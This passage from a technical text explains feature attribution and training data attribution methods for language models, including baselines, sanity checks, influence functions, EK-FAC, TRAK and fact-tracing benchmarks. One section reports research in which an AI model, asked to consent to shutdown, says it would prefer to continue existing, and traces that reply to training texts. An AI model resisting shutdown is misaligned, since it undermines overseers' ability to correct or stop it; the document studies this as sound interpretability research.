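A black picture is a plausible baseline for an image, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of zero. They concede that these correspond to no valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects this for models that write from left to right, because they never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information. Some other models train on text in which a special mask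 token replaces some of the words, so that token is a natural baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared it with padding. The scores account only for the difference from the baseline's output, so that output should ideally be near zero. For inputs of 100 tokens, it was 0.07 when every token was a mask and 1.12 when every token was padding. For a single token, however, it was 1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding, so even the mask was far from neutral.

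The counterfactual input can also serve as the baseline. Suppose each word is one token, and the path runs from "The parent" to "The parents". "The" is the same at both ends, so its score is 0, and "parents" gets the entire difference in output. This result is clear but narrow, and integrated gradients adds nothing here to a comparison of the two runs. With a zero baseline, "The" could receive a share, because the method then compares the model's preference for "are" over "is" after these words with its preference after a blank input.

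Shapley values raise the same issue in the definition of $v(S)$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish replacing the missing parts of the input with reference values from averaging over the values that are likely given the remaining parts. Using reference values can produce impossible inputs, while averaging over likely values requires a model of the data. The two methods agree in general only if the parts of the input are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not.

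### Checking the scores

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test because grammar determines which word should matter. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) applied attribution methods to the logit difference between the two verb forms in about 29,000 natural sentences. They counted how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, gradient times input placed the subject in the top two 36.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for random scores. In GPT-2 small, it did slightly worse than random.

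Other methods did much better. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the measurement at the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it added to the next layer's sums. AttnLRP, a variant that also passes credit through the attention weights, found the subject 88.4% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B, using roughly as much computation as a gradient. In GPT-2 small it found the subject 70.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the related method ALTI-Logit. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the methods ranked differently in the two models. They left out integrated gradients because, without a known answer, a user has no criterion for choosing the baseline.

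These results depend on the assumption that a model which picks the right verb does so by using the subject. LRP also has a theoretical weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different LRP scores. Scores meant to describe how the output depends on the input must be the same for both networks.

When grammar does not determine which tokens matter, researchers usually delete the highest-scoring tokens and measure how far the probability of the correct next word falls. In *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), scores computed without regard to which word was correct matched or beat integrated gradients and gradient times input in most of these tests. A good result therefore does not show that a method found the evidence for a particular word. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*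 (2026) identifies a flaw in tests that use the scores as probabilities of keeping each token. A method with higher average scores keeps more of the text and can seem more faithful for that reason alone.

### Random weights and conflicting scores

A method that explains what a network has learned should give a different result once that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers, where the scores form a map of the important pixels. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The maps from plain gradients changed, but Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, and Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible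 parts of the picture.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes such results to how these methods add up the weights of active neurons. Pixels that activate many neurons score highly even if those neurons don't matter to the decision.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but the correlation between the old and new rankings of pixels, with signs included, fell to about zero almost at once. The bird stayed visible because gradient times input multiplies a slope by the input, and integrated gradients multiplies a slope by the input's distance from the baseline. A black pixel with a black baseline therefore scores 0 whatever the weights are, which preserves the object's outline. *Investigating sanity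 checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps from integrated gradients without this multiplication did respond to random weights.

The randomisation test can mislead. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that randomising from the top down leaves some structure of the input intact in the lower layers, which can keep the similarity high even for a method that depends on the weights. A method can also pass the test and still be inaccurate. Plain gradients, which passed Adebayo and colleagues' test, found the subject in Llama-3.2-1B only 28.3% of the time.

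Different methods can also give conflicting results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six methods to a network that sorts news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, under 10% of the 11 highest-scoring words held the same position in both lists. This measure is strict, since swapping two neighbouring words counts as two mismatches. When order is ignored, gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such conflicts in their work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, participants either used an arbitrary rule to resolve the conflict, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

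Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they can measure different things. At $x = 2$ in the saturation example, the gradient of 0 correctly shows that a small change would have no effect, and the integrated gradient of 1 correctly gives the total rise from the baseline. Mistakes arise when someone uses one of these values to measure the other quantity.

### When complete and linear scores are no better than guessing

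Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about that mistake in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that are both complete and *linear*. If a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, a linear method gives each input the score it would get from that input's function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, have both properties.

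With a single input, completeness alone is enough to cause the problem. Consider three functions on the way from baseline 0 to $x = 2$:

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Just around 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | Flat |
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | Rising |
| $\min(3x/2,\ 2 - x/2)$ | 0 | 1 | Falling |

Every complete method gives all three a score of 1, so one can't tell from the score whether a slightly larger input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, since a model may depend on only one of them.

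In the general theorem, a user tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. *Sensitivity* and *specificity* are the rates at which the user recognises each kind, in the worst case over all models that fit it. For any rule the user might adopt,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the model does equally well. The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that region with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

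Training may not produce worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The networks were small, and none were language models.

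The assumptions also limit what the theorem implies for prompts. It concerns a small region around an embedding, and asking what would happen if "parents" were "parent" is a different question. If "The parent" is the baseline, completeness answers that question exactly, because the attributions sum to the change in output between the two prompts. A score computed against zero embeddings, however, may not predict the effect of some other edit.

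Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose the question is whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output can't change faster than the input. Testing random values within that range never wrongly flags a model as sensitive, and by their formula five tests detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time. The same guarantee for ten inputs that may vary together takes roughly 20,000 tests, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Direct querying is therefore reliable for a narrow question, but an open-ended search through a long prompt requires too many tests. Another response is to give up the two properties, as *Prospector Heads* (2024) does with a separate trained module whose scores need not add up to the prediction. The theorem doesn't apply to such a method,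 but that alone doesn't guarantee accurate scores.

### The word but not the feature

Even a correct score shows only which parts of the prompt the output depends on. Yin and Neubig give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word, here "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". When they explained why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the important word was "dog". When the alternative was "walking", it was "stop". Scores for a single output mix evidence about grammar with evidence about meaning, and comparing the output with an alternative separates some of that evidence. But the researcher has to choose the alternative, and a high score for "parents" still does not show whether the model used a general feature for plural nouns or a narrower one for parents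 as a couple.

Superposition does not disturb the total, but it stays hidden inside it. If a token's embedding is a sum of feature directions $w_k$ with strengths $f_k$, gradient times input gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial e} \cdot e = \sum_k f_k \left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial e} \cdot w_k\right)$$

Suppose the embedding is the earlier mixture of A and B in the plane, and $m$ is the linear readout of A. The token then scores 0.5, the sum of +1 from A and −0.5 from B's interference. A alone at half strength would give the same score. With enough interference, a token could score zero while the model reads a strong feature from it.

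## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

A score for "parents" can show that the model relied on that word, which it learned to do from its training data. *Training data attribution* gives each training example $z$ a score for its contribution to the behaviour. The prompt now stays fixed while the weights $\theta$ vary, so we write the behaviour measurement as a function of the weights, $\phi(\theta)$. In the running example, $\phi$ is still the logit difference between "are" and "is" after "The parents".

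Most of the methods work for any differentiable $\phi$, including one that averages over many prompts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how models learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Its $\phi$ is the average log-probability of such refusals over 300 test questions, including how long it will be before AI takes over the world. The training examples predicted to strengthen the behaviour included a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal.

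### Retraining without each example

The ideal test is to remove one example, train the model again and measure the difference. This is *leave-one-out retraining*:

$$\Delta\phi(z) = \phi\big(\theta^*(\mathcal{D} \setminus z)\big) - \phi\big(\theta^*(\mathcal{D})\big)$$

Here $\theta^*(\mathcal{D})$ stands for the weights that training on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ produces. Scoring $N$ examples takes $N$ extra training runs. A large language model learns from many millions of texts, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, put the cost of pretraining one at millions of dollars.

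Leave-one-out retraining would have problems even with unlimited computing power. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. As Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, dropping one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect compared with this variation, so a reliable score would need many runs with the example and many without it. It also misses redundancy, just as deleting one word at a time does. If the dataset contains a text twice, removing one copy may change almost nothing.

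### Deriving the influence function

An *influence function* estimates how $\phi$ would change if one example counted slightly more or less. Koh and Liang brought the idea from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average training loss, $L(z, \theta)$ the loss on example $z$, and $\theta^*$ the weights that minimise $J$. Now let $z$ count a little more by adding $\epsilon L(z, \theta)$ to the average. The new minimum, $\theta(\epsilon)$, depends on $\epsilon$. At any minimum the gradient is zero, so

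$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. The first term gives $H\, d\theta/d\epsilon$, where the *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The second gives $\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$, because everything else in it is still multiplied by $\epsilon$. Solving for the change in the weights gives

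$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

By the chain rule, the effect on the behaviour is

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would raise $\phi$. Each example has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 along one weight and 0.1 along another, and the gradient for $z$ is 1 along both. For each unit of $\epsilon$, the formula gives a movement of 0.1 in the first weight and 10 in the second. The first weight moves less because changing it would raise the loss on other examples more quickly.

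The influence calculation can be checked by hand for the mean of 1, 2 and 6. The mean is the value of $\theta$ that minimises the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, so $\theta^* = 3$. Here $\phi$ is $\theta$ itself, the curvature is 1, and the gradient for the example 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so the influence of that example is $-1 \times 1 \times (-3) = 3$. Removing it corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/3$, which gives a predicted change of $-1$ and a predicted mean of 2. The actual mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

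The exact solution shows where the error comes from:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \frac{3 + 6\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}$$

The influence function approximates this curve by its tangent at $\epsilon = 0$. But dropping the 6 also reduces the curvature of the loss from 1 to 2/3, so the mean moves further than the influence function predicts. For a mean of $N$ numbers, the true change is $N/(N-1)$ times the predicted one, which is 1.5 times for three numbers and about 1.001 times for a thousand.

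### What the score estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that it curves upwards in every direction there (so $H$ is *positive definite*), and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate all three assumptions. Their losses often have many equally good minima connected by flat directions, where the curvature is zero, so $H$ has no inverse. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, at a point where the curvature may be negative in some directions. The formula can then imply that giving an example more weight raises the loss on that example.

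Researchers therefore replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is the *Gauss–Newton Hessian*, computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of its weights near their current values. This rules out negative curvature for the usual losses. The *damping* term $\lambda I$ adds a small positive constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so the matrix always has an inverse.

These look like numerical repairs, but Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that they change what the score estimates. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at which training stopped. The repaired formula approximates the effect of changing $\epsilon$ in

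$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

The *Bregman divergence* $D_i$ measures how far the model's prediction on example $i$ has moved from its prediction at $\theta^s$. The last term penalises changes to the weights. The solution, called the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF), describes how a trained model would change if it had to fit $z$ slightly better or worse while keeping its other predictions nearly fixed.

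On five image networks, influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF but only −0.55 to 0.51 with actual retraining. Most of the mismatch arose because retraining starts from scratch, has no damping, and lets a model that hasn't finished training keep improving on all the other data. The linear approximation and approximate inversion caused much smaller errors.

In the "The parents" example, the score therefore estimates how sensitive the finished model is to a training text. It does not show whether the model would have learned agreement without that text. Grosse and colleagues also expect influence functions to miss events that happen during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

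Another way to estimate the effect of an example is to follow it through training, which researchers call *unrolled differentiation*. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the weights at step $t$ with respect to $\epsilon$. If every step uses the whole dataset with learning rate $\eta$, then

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta\,\big(H_t\, r_t + \nabla L(z, \theta_t)\big)$$

Each step adds a new contribution from $z$ and changes the effect of earlier ones. In the example with 1, 2 and 6, suppose $\theta$ starts at 0 and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.5. It reaches 1.5, but would have reached 0.5 without the contribution from the 6. Unrolling predicts exactly 0.5, while the influence function evaluated at 1.5 predicts 0 because it assumes that training has finished.

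The two methods agree if training lasts long enough. Once $r_t$ stops changing, the bracket must be zero, which gives the influence function again, $r = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version for networks with many minima and randomly chosen batches, apart from a component along flat directions. Their proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks suitably, training settles at a local minimum, and $z$ does not push the weights along the flat directions.

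They interpret the score as a shift in the distribution of models that training could produce. Adding the predicted change to a trained model then gives an approximate sample from the models that training without $z$ would produce. An average can hide part of this shift. In one of their regression tasks, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

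For language models, it is doubtful that training has run long enough for influence estimates to match the results of retraining. In a small transformer that Bae, Ng and colleagues trained on text, unfinished training was the largest source of mismatch between the two. It is therefore safer to interpret a score computed from a language model's final weights as an estimate of the PBRF.

### Making the Hessian small enough to use

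A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. Its part of the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ in total. Researchers can avoid storing this matrix by solving iteratively for the product of its inverse and a vector. LiSSA, the usual method of this kind, may need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and must start again for every new behaviour.

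K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) instead uses the structure of the gradients. It treats each layer separately. Let $a_i$ be the activation entering a layer at input $i$, and $g_k$ the gradient of the loss with respect to output $k$. For one token, the gradient for the weight connecting them is $a_i g_k$. With a language model's usual loss, each entry of $G$ is an average product of two such gradients, where the next tokens are sampled from the model. K-FAC splits the average in two:

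$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j\, g_k g_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]\; \mathbb{E}[g_k g_l]$$

The approximation would be exact if the activations were independent of the gradients. The two averages on the right are matrices, $A$ and $S$, each 4,096 by 4,096, with about 34 million entries in total. The approximate $G$ is their *Kronecker product*, the matrix of all products of an entry of $A$ with an entry of $S$. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of $A^{-1}$ and $S^{-1}$, so K-FAC inverts only the two small matrices.

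EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) estimates the loss's curvature more accurately than K-FAC. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from $A$ and one from $S$, gives a direction in the space of the layer's weights, for a total of 16.8 million directions. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction by multiplying the pair's two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but replaces this product with the average squared gradient measured along each one.

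| Curvature matrix for the layer | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Full block of the Hessian | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ |
| K-FAC | About 34 million |
| EK-FAC | About 50 million |
| Identity matrix (no correction) | None |

Grosse and colleagues fitted EK-FAC once per model and reused it for every behaviour. It was as accurate as LiSSA, and orders of magnitude faster when they studied several behaviours. They scored only the MLP weights, so they may have missed influence that passes through attention. In a language model with about 1.6 million MLP and attention weights, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that attention held 25% of those weights and accounted for 14.5% of the total influence.

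With EK-FAC, most of the compute goes into calculating the training gradients. Researchers calculate $\nabla\phi^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ once, then take its dot product with the gradient of every candidate text. Doing this for the whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and its completion, but this filter misses texts that are related only in meaning. They also searched unfiltered texts, using each training gradient for many behaviours at once.

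Storing the gradients would avoid recomputing them for later searches, but one gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, keep a limited number of directions and store one bit for each. On models with up to 32 billion weights, their method used less than 16 kilobytes per example and was competitive with other compression methods that used over 100 times as much.

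### Alternatives to an inverse Hessian

The alternative that requires the least computation replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product between two gradients. TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020) adds up these dot products over several checkpoints saved during training, multiplying each by the learning rate at that checkpoint. It needs no curvature estimate and partly accounts for how the model changed during training. However, a text with a very large gradient can dominate the ranking. Cosine similarity avoids this by dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients.

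Ignoring curvature can make the results much worse. When Grosse and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 810 million weights, the texts EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the prompt and completion, while the plain dot product's top texts had no noticeable connection to them.

Many researchers also save computation by using the gradients of only some layers. An earlier study favoured the word embeddings, on the grounds that gradients from different examples cancel less there. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found this cancellation an unreliable guide to which layers to use. When they used the scores to filter out harmful training examples, they got better results from the middle attention layers.

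Datamodels, the regressions fitted to models trained on different subsets of the data, are closer to the ideal test because they measure the effects of actual retraining instead of relying on a local approximation. But they require too many training runs to be practical for large models. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs far fewer. It compresses the gradients by projecting them onto random directions and treats the model as linear in this smaller space, where the curvature matrix is small enough to invert directly. It then averages the scores over several trained models.

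TrackStar applies a similar idea to the pretraining data of language models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as approximating the Hessian from randomly projected gradients. Projection shortens the gradient vectors, so the method can scale to a very large corpus, but it also discards some of the information in each gradient.

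Their own method works in the opposite direction. They briefly train one copy of the model to make the generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, then measure how much the loss on each training example differs between the two. The influence formula gives a reason to expect this to work, because $H$ is symmetric and so, to first order, training on a test text affects the loss on a training text as much as the training text affects the loss on the test text. The method needs no separate gradient for each training example, but because it ranks examples by the absolute difference in loss, it does not distinguish texts that made the output more likely from those that made it less likely.

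Unrolling suits models that have not converged or that went through several stages of training, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. It usually requires storing every intermediate state of the model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) introduces SOURCE, which avoids this by dividing training into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each. The experiments used 6 checkpoints instead of one per training step. SOURCE can also account for the optimiser and for the stage at which an example appeared.

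*MAGIC* (2025) computes the exact derivative through the entire training run. It reconstructs earlier states as needed, so for a run of $T$ steps it stores only about $\log T$ states but takes $T + T \log T$ training steps. If the logarithm is to base 2, a run of 1,000 steps would take about 11,000. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that the underlying algorithm works for models with billions of weights and runs of thousands of steps. One such calculation scores every training example for one behaviour, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that these scores can predict the effect of removing any subset of the examples. However, the scores describe one particular run, and the derivative is informative only if the training procedure is smooth enough.

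*Bayesian influence functions* avoid the Hessian by sampling. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, take many random samples of weights near the trained ones, favouring weights with a low training loss. The score is then

$$\text{BIF}(z, \phi) = -\text{Cov}\big(L(z, \theta),\, \phi(\theta)\big)$$

The score is positive if $\phi$ tends to be high when the loss on $z$ is low. For the mean of 1, 2 and 6, this gives the same prediction as the influence function, which is 2. In a network, the covariance can also capture effects that a single gradient and curvature matrix leave out.

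Kreer and colleagues' method samples sets of weights near the trained ones. It has no fitting stage, but each sample requires running the model on all the training and test examples. They recommend it for small numbers of prompts and for comparing individual tokens, while EK-FAC is more efficient when many searches reuse the same fit. In Pythia-2.8b, their method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". Sampling around a large network's weights is difficult and may be biased, and researchers have no settled way to choose how far from the trained weights to sample.

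### Influential texts in large language models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. They studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. Before that, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million weights. For most of the analysis, Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million pretraining texts per prompt, a small part of the corpus.

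When a user in one dialogue asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, it replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential training texts shared short phrases with this reply but little meaning. One was a news article about an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science fiction passage in which a spaceship's crew talk to Hal, a computer that one of them suspects is lonely. Another influential text was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

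Larger models drew on texts related by theme, while smaller ones depended more on shared words. The same change appeared in programming, mathematics and text in other languages. The comparison used the same method for models of every size, so the method's general preference for certain texts cannot easily explain the difference. But the method's errors might also change with model size, and among the language models, its accuracy was checked only on the smallest.

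Even for the largest model, training texts had substantial influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. A text that named George Washington before mentioning the first presidency would therefore contribute little to completing "The first President of the United States was". In this respect, the models generalised less than the thematic matches suggest.

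Influence was also spread over many texts. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. For the eight prompts whose highest scores were plotted, no text scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The assistant's reply about being shut down therefore did not come from memorising a single story about Hal. The models in these experiments had received only pretraining, so the results help explain how a model became able to produce such a reply, but not why fine-tuning made an assistant give it.

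### Overlapping features in a gradient dot product

Shared features can make two gradients similar, but so can overlap between different features. For one layer and one token from each text, let $a$ and $a'$ be the incoming activations and $g$ and $g'$ the gradients with respect to the layer's outputs. Since each weight's gradient is a product $a_i g_k$, the dot product of the two full gradients factors into

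$$(a \cdot a')\,(g \cdot g')$$

If the activations are sums of feature directions $w_i$ with strengths $f_i$ and $f'_i$, the first factor becomes

$$a \cdot a' = \sum_i f_i f'_i\, |w_i|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i f'_j\, (w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The left-hand sum comes from features that both texts share, and the right-hand sum is interference. In the plane with three features, a training text with only A and a test text with only B have no feature in common, yet $a \cdot a' = -0.5$, so the score is nonzero unless $g \cdot g'$ is zero. The gradient of a text is a sum over its tokens, so a training text of 512 tokens and a prompt of 10 have 5,120 pairs of tokens in every layer that can add interference terms. Many of these terms will have opposite signs and cancel.

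A curvature correction can remove some of this interference. K-FAC replaces $a \cdot a'$ with $a^\top A^{-1} a'$, ignoring damping. If A and B are the only features and never occur together, this value is zero for a text with A and a text with B, even though the two features' directions overlap. If A, B and C occur one at a time and equally often, $A^{-1}$ is twice the identity matrix, so it doubles both the contribution from shared features and the interference, and their ratio stays the same. The correction can separate overlapping features when there are enough dimensions for all of them, but not in this case of superposition.

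Training on a text with only B can change the readout of A, so this interference is not necessarily an error in the score. However, a high score does not show that the text contains A or taught the model about A. For example, a high score for "The parents" could come from a text about plural nouns, or from one whose features merely overlap with the feature for plurals.

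## Checking the training examples found

A high-scoring text can look relevant without having affected the model, so researchers can't confirm its effect just by reading it. They instead retrain the model on altered data, or check whether a method finds texts already known to contain the answer. These tests often give conflicting results.

### Retraining on part of the data

The most direct test is to remove the highest-scoring texts, retrain the model and measure how much the behaviour weakens. Removing hundreds of texts at once usually has a larger effect than removing one, so the effect is easier to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Losing any data can harm a model, so researchers also retrain it with the same number of randomly chosen texts removed. A much larger effect from removing the highest-scoring texts shows that the group mattered, but not which texts in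 it did, or whether the method missed others that mattered just as much.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced a broader test, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). Researchers draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each. If $\tau_i$ is the score of example $i$, the prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the measured results:

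$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\phi(\theta^*(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

Suppose texts A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 2, 1 and −1, and retraining on four subsets gives these results:

| Training subset | Sum of scores | $\phi$ after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 2.1 |
| A and C | 5 | 2.4 |
| B and C | 3 | 1.0 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.3 |

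The two orders differ only in the top two places. If $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{M(M^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{60} = 0.8$$

Doubling every attribution score would leave the linear datamodeling score (LDS) unchanged. As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, the LDS therefore doesn't test whether the predicted changes are the right size. The paper also points out that adding up individual scores can lose joint effects. Suppose a behaviour appears only if the training data contain both A and B, or both C and D. The four texts play equal roles, so they should get equal scores. Adding these scores gives the same prediction for all six possible pairs, although only two of them produce the behaviour.

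The LDS usually takes 100 to 500 subsets, often with several training runs on each to average out randomness. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that a few runs per subset leave the score too low. Let $\lambda$ be the variance in $\phi$ between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. With $R$ runs per subset, an ordinary correlation shrinks to

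$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

A small image classifier had an estimated typical $\lambda$ of 3.43, so with five runs even a perfect method would score only about 0.77. For two language models, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and 0.39, so a perfect method would lose only a few percent of its score. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. This correction reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

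Even so, retraining a large model hundreds of times is too expensive. For models with 1 to 32 billion weights, Heo and colleagues instead measured how well their compressed scores reproduced EK-FAC's ranking. Across the settings they tried on GPT-2, agreement with EK-FAC on the top 20 texts correlated at 0.95 with the LDS. Agreement is therefore a reasonable way to compare compression methods, but it can't reveal an error in EK-FAC itself.

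Retraining may also not be the right standard for every purpose. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) argues that the average result of many new training runs is not the only ground truth for explaining one particular model. This matters for influence functions because their scores describe the finished model.

### Finding the text that states a fact

If researchers know which training texts state a fact, they can check whether a method ranks those texts highly. A common measure is the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct text. The MRR is 1 if the first correct text always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

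The usual baseline is BM25, a word-matching formula that *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) calls dominant in modern search systems. For a query $q$ and a document $d$,

$$\text{BM25}(q, d) = \sum_{w \in q} \log\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_w}{f_w + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\overline{|d|}}\right)}$$

Here $n_w$ of the $N$ documents contain the word $w$, which occurs $f_w$ times in $d$. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. Among a million documents, a word that occurs in ten of them gets a weight of about 11.5, and one that occurs in half of them gets 0.7. The fraction grows each time the word is repeated, but by less each time, and it is smaller for documents longer than the average $\overline{|d|}$. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control these two effects.

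BM25 doesn't use the model, so its rankings can't show which texts the model learned from, but it still scores highest on many of these tests. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 300 million weights on short factual texts, BM25 reached an MRR of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. When they retrained the model without TRAK's top texts, accuracy on the facts fell by 34%, compared with 10% without BM25's top texts and 12% without the texts that actually stated the facts.

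In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages of the pretraining data for a model with 8 billion weights and found the same split. BM25 had an MRR of 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338. Since they couldn't retrain the model, they gave the finished model one extra training step on each top-ranked passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.83. A single training step follows a gradient, so this test probably favours methods that compare gradients. Park and colleagues' retraining test avoids that bias, but it used a much smaller model.

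Park and colleagues conclude that finding a source that supports a statement differs from finding the data that caused a model to make it. A low mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method has failed to find causes. Someone who wants a citation can use BM25, a keyword-search method.

### Filtering a property out of the corpus

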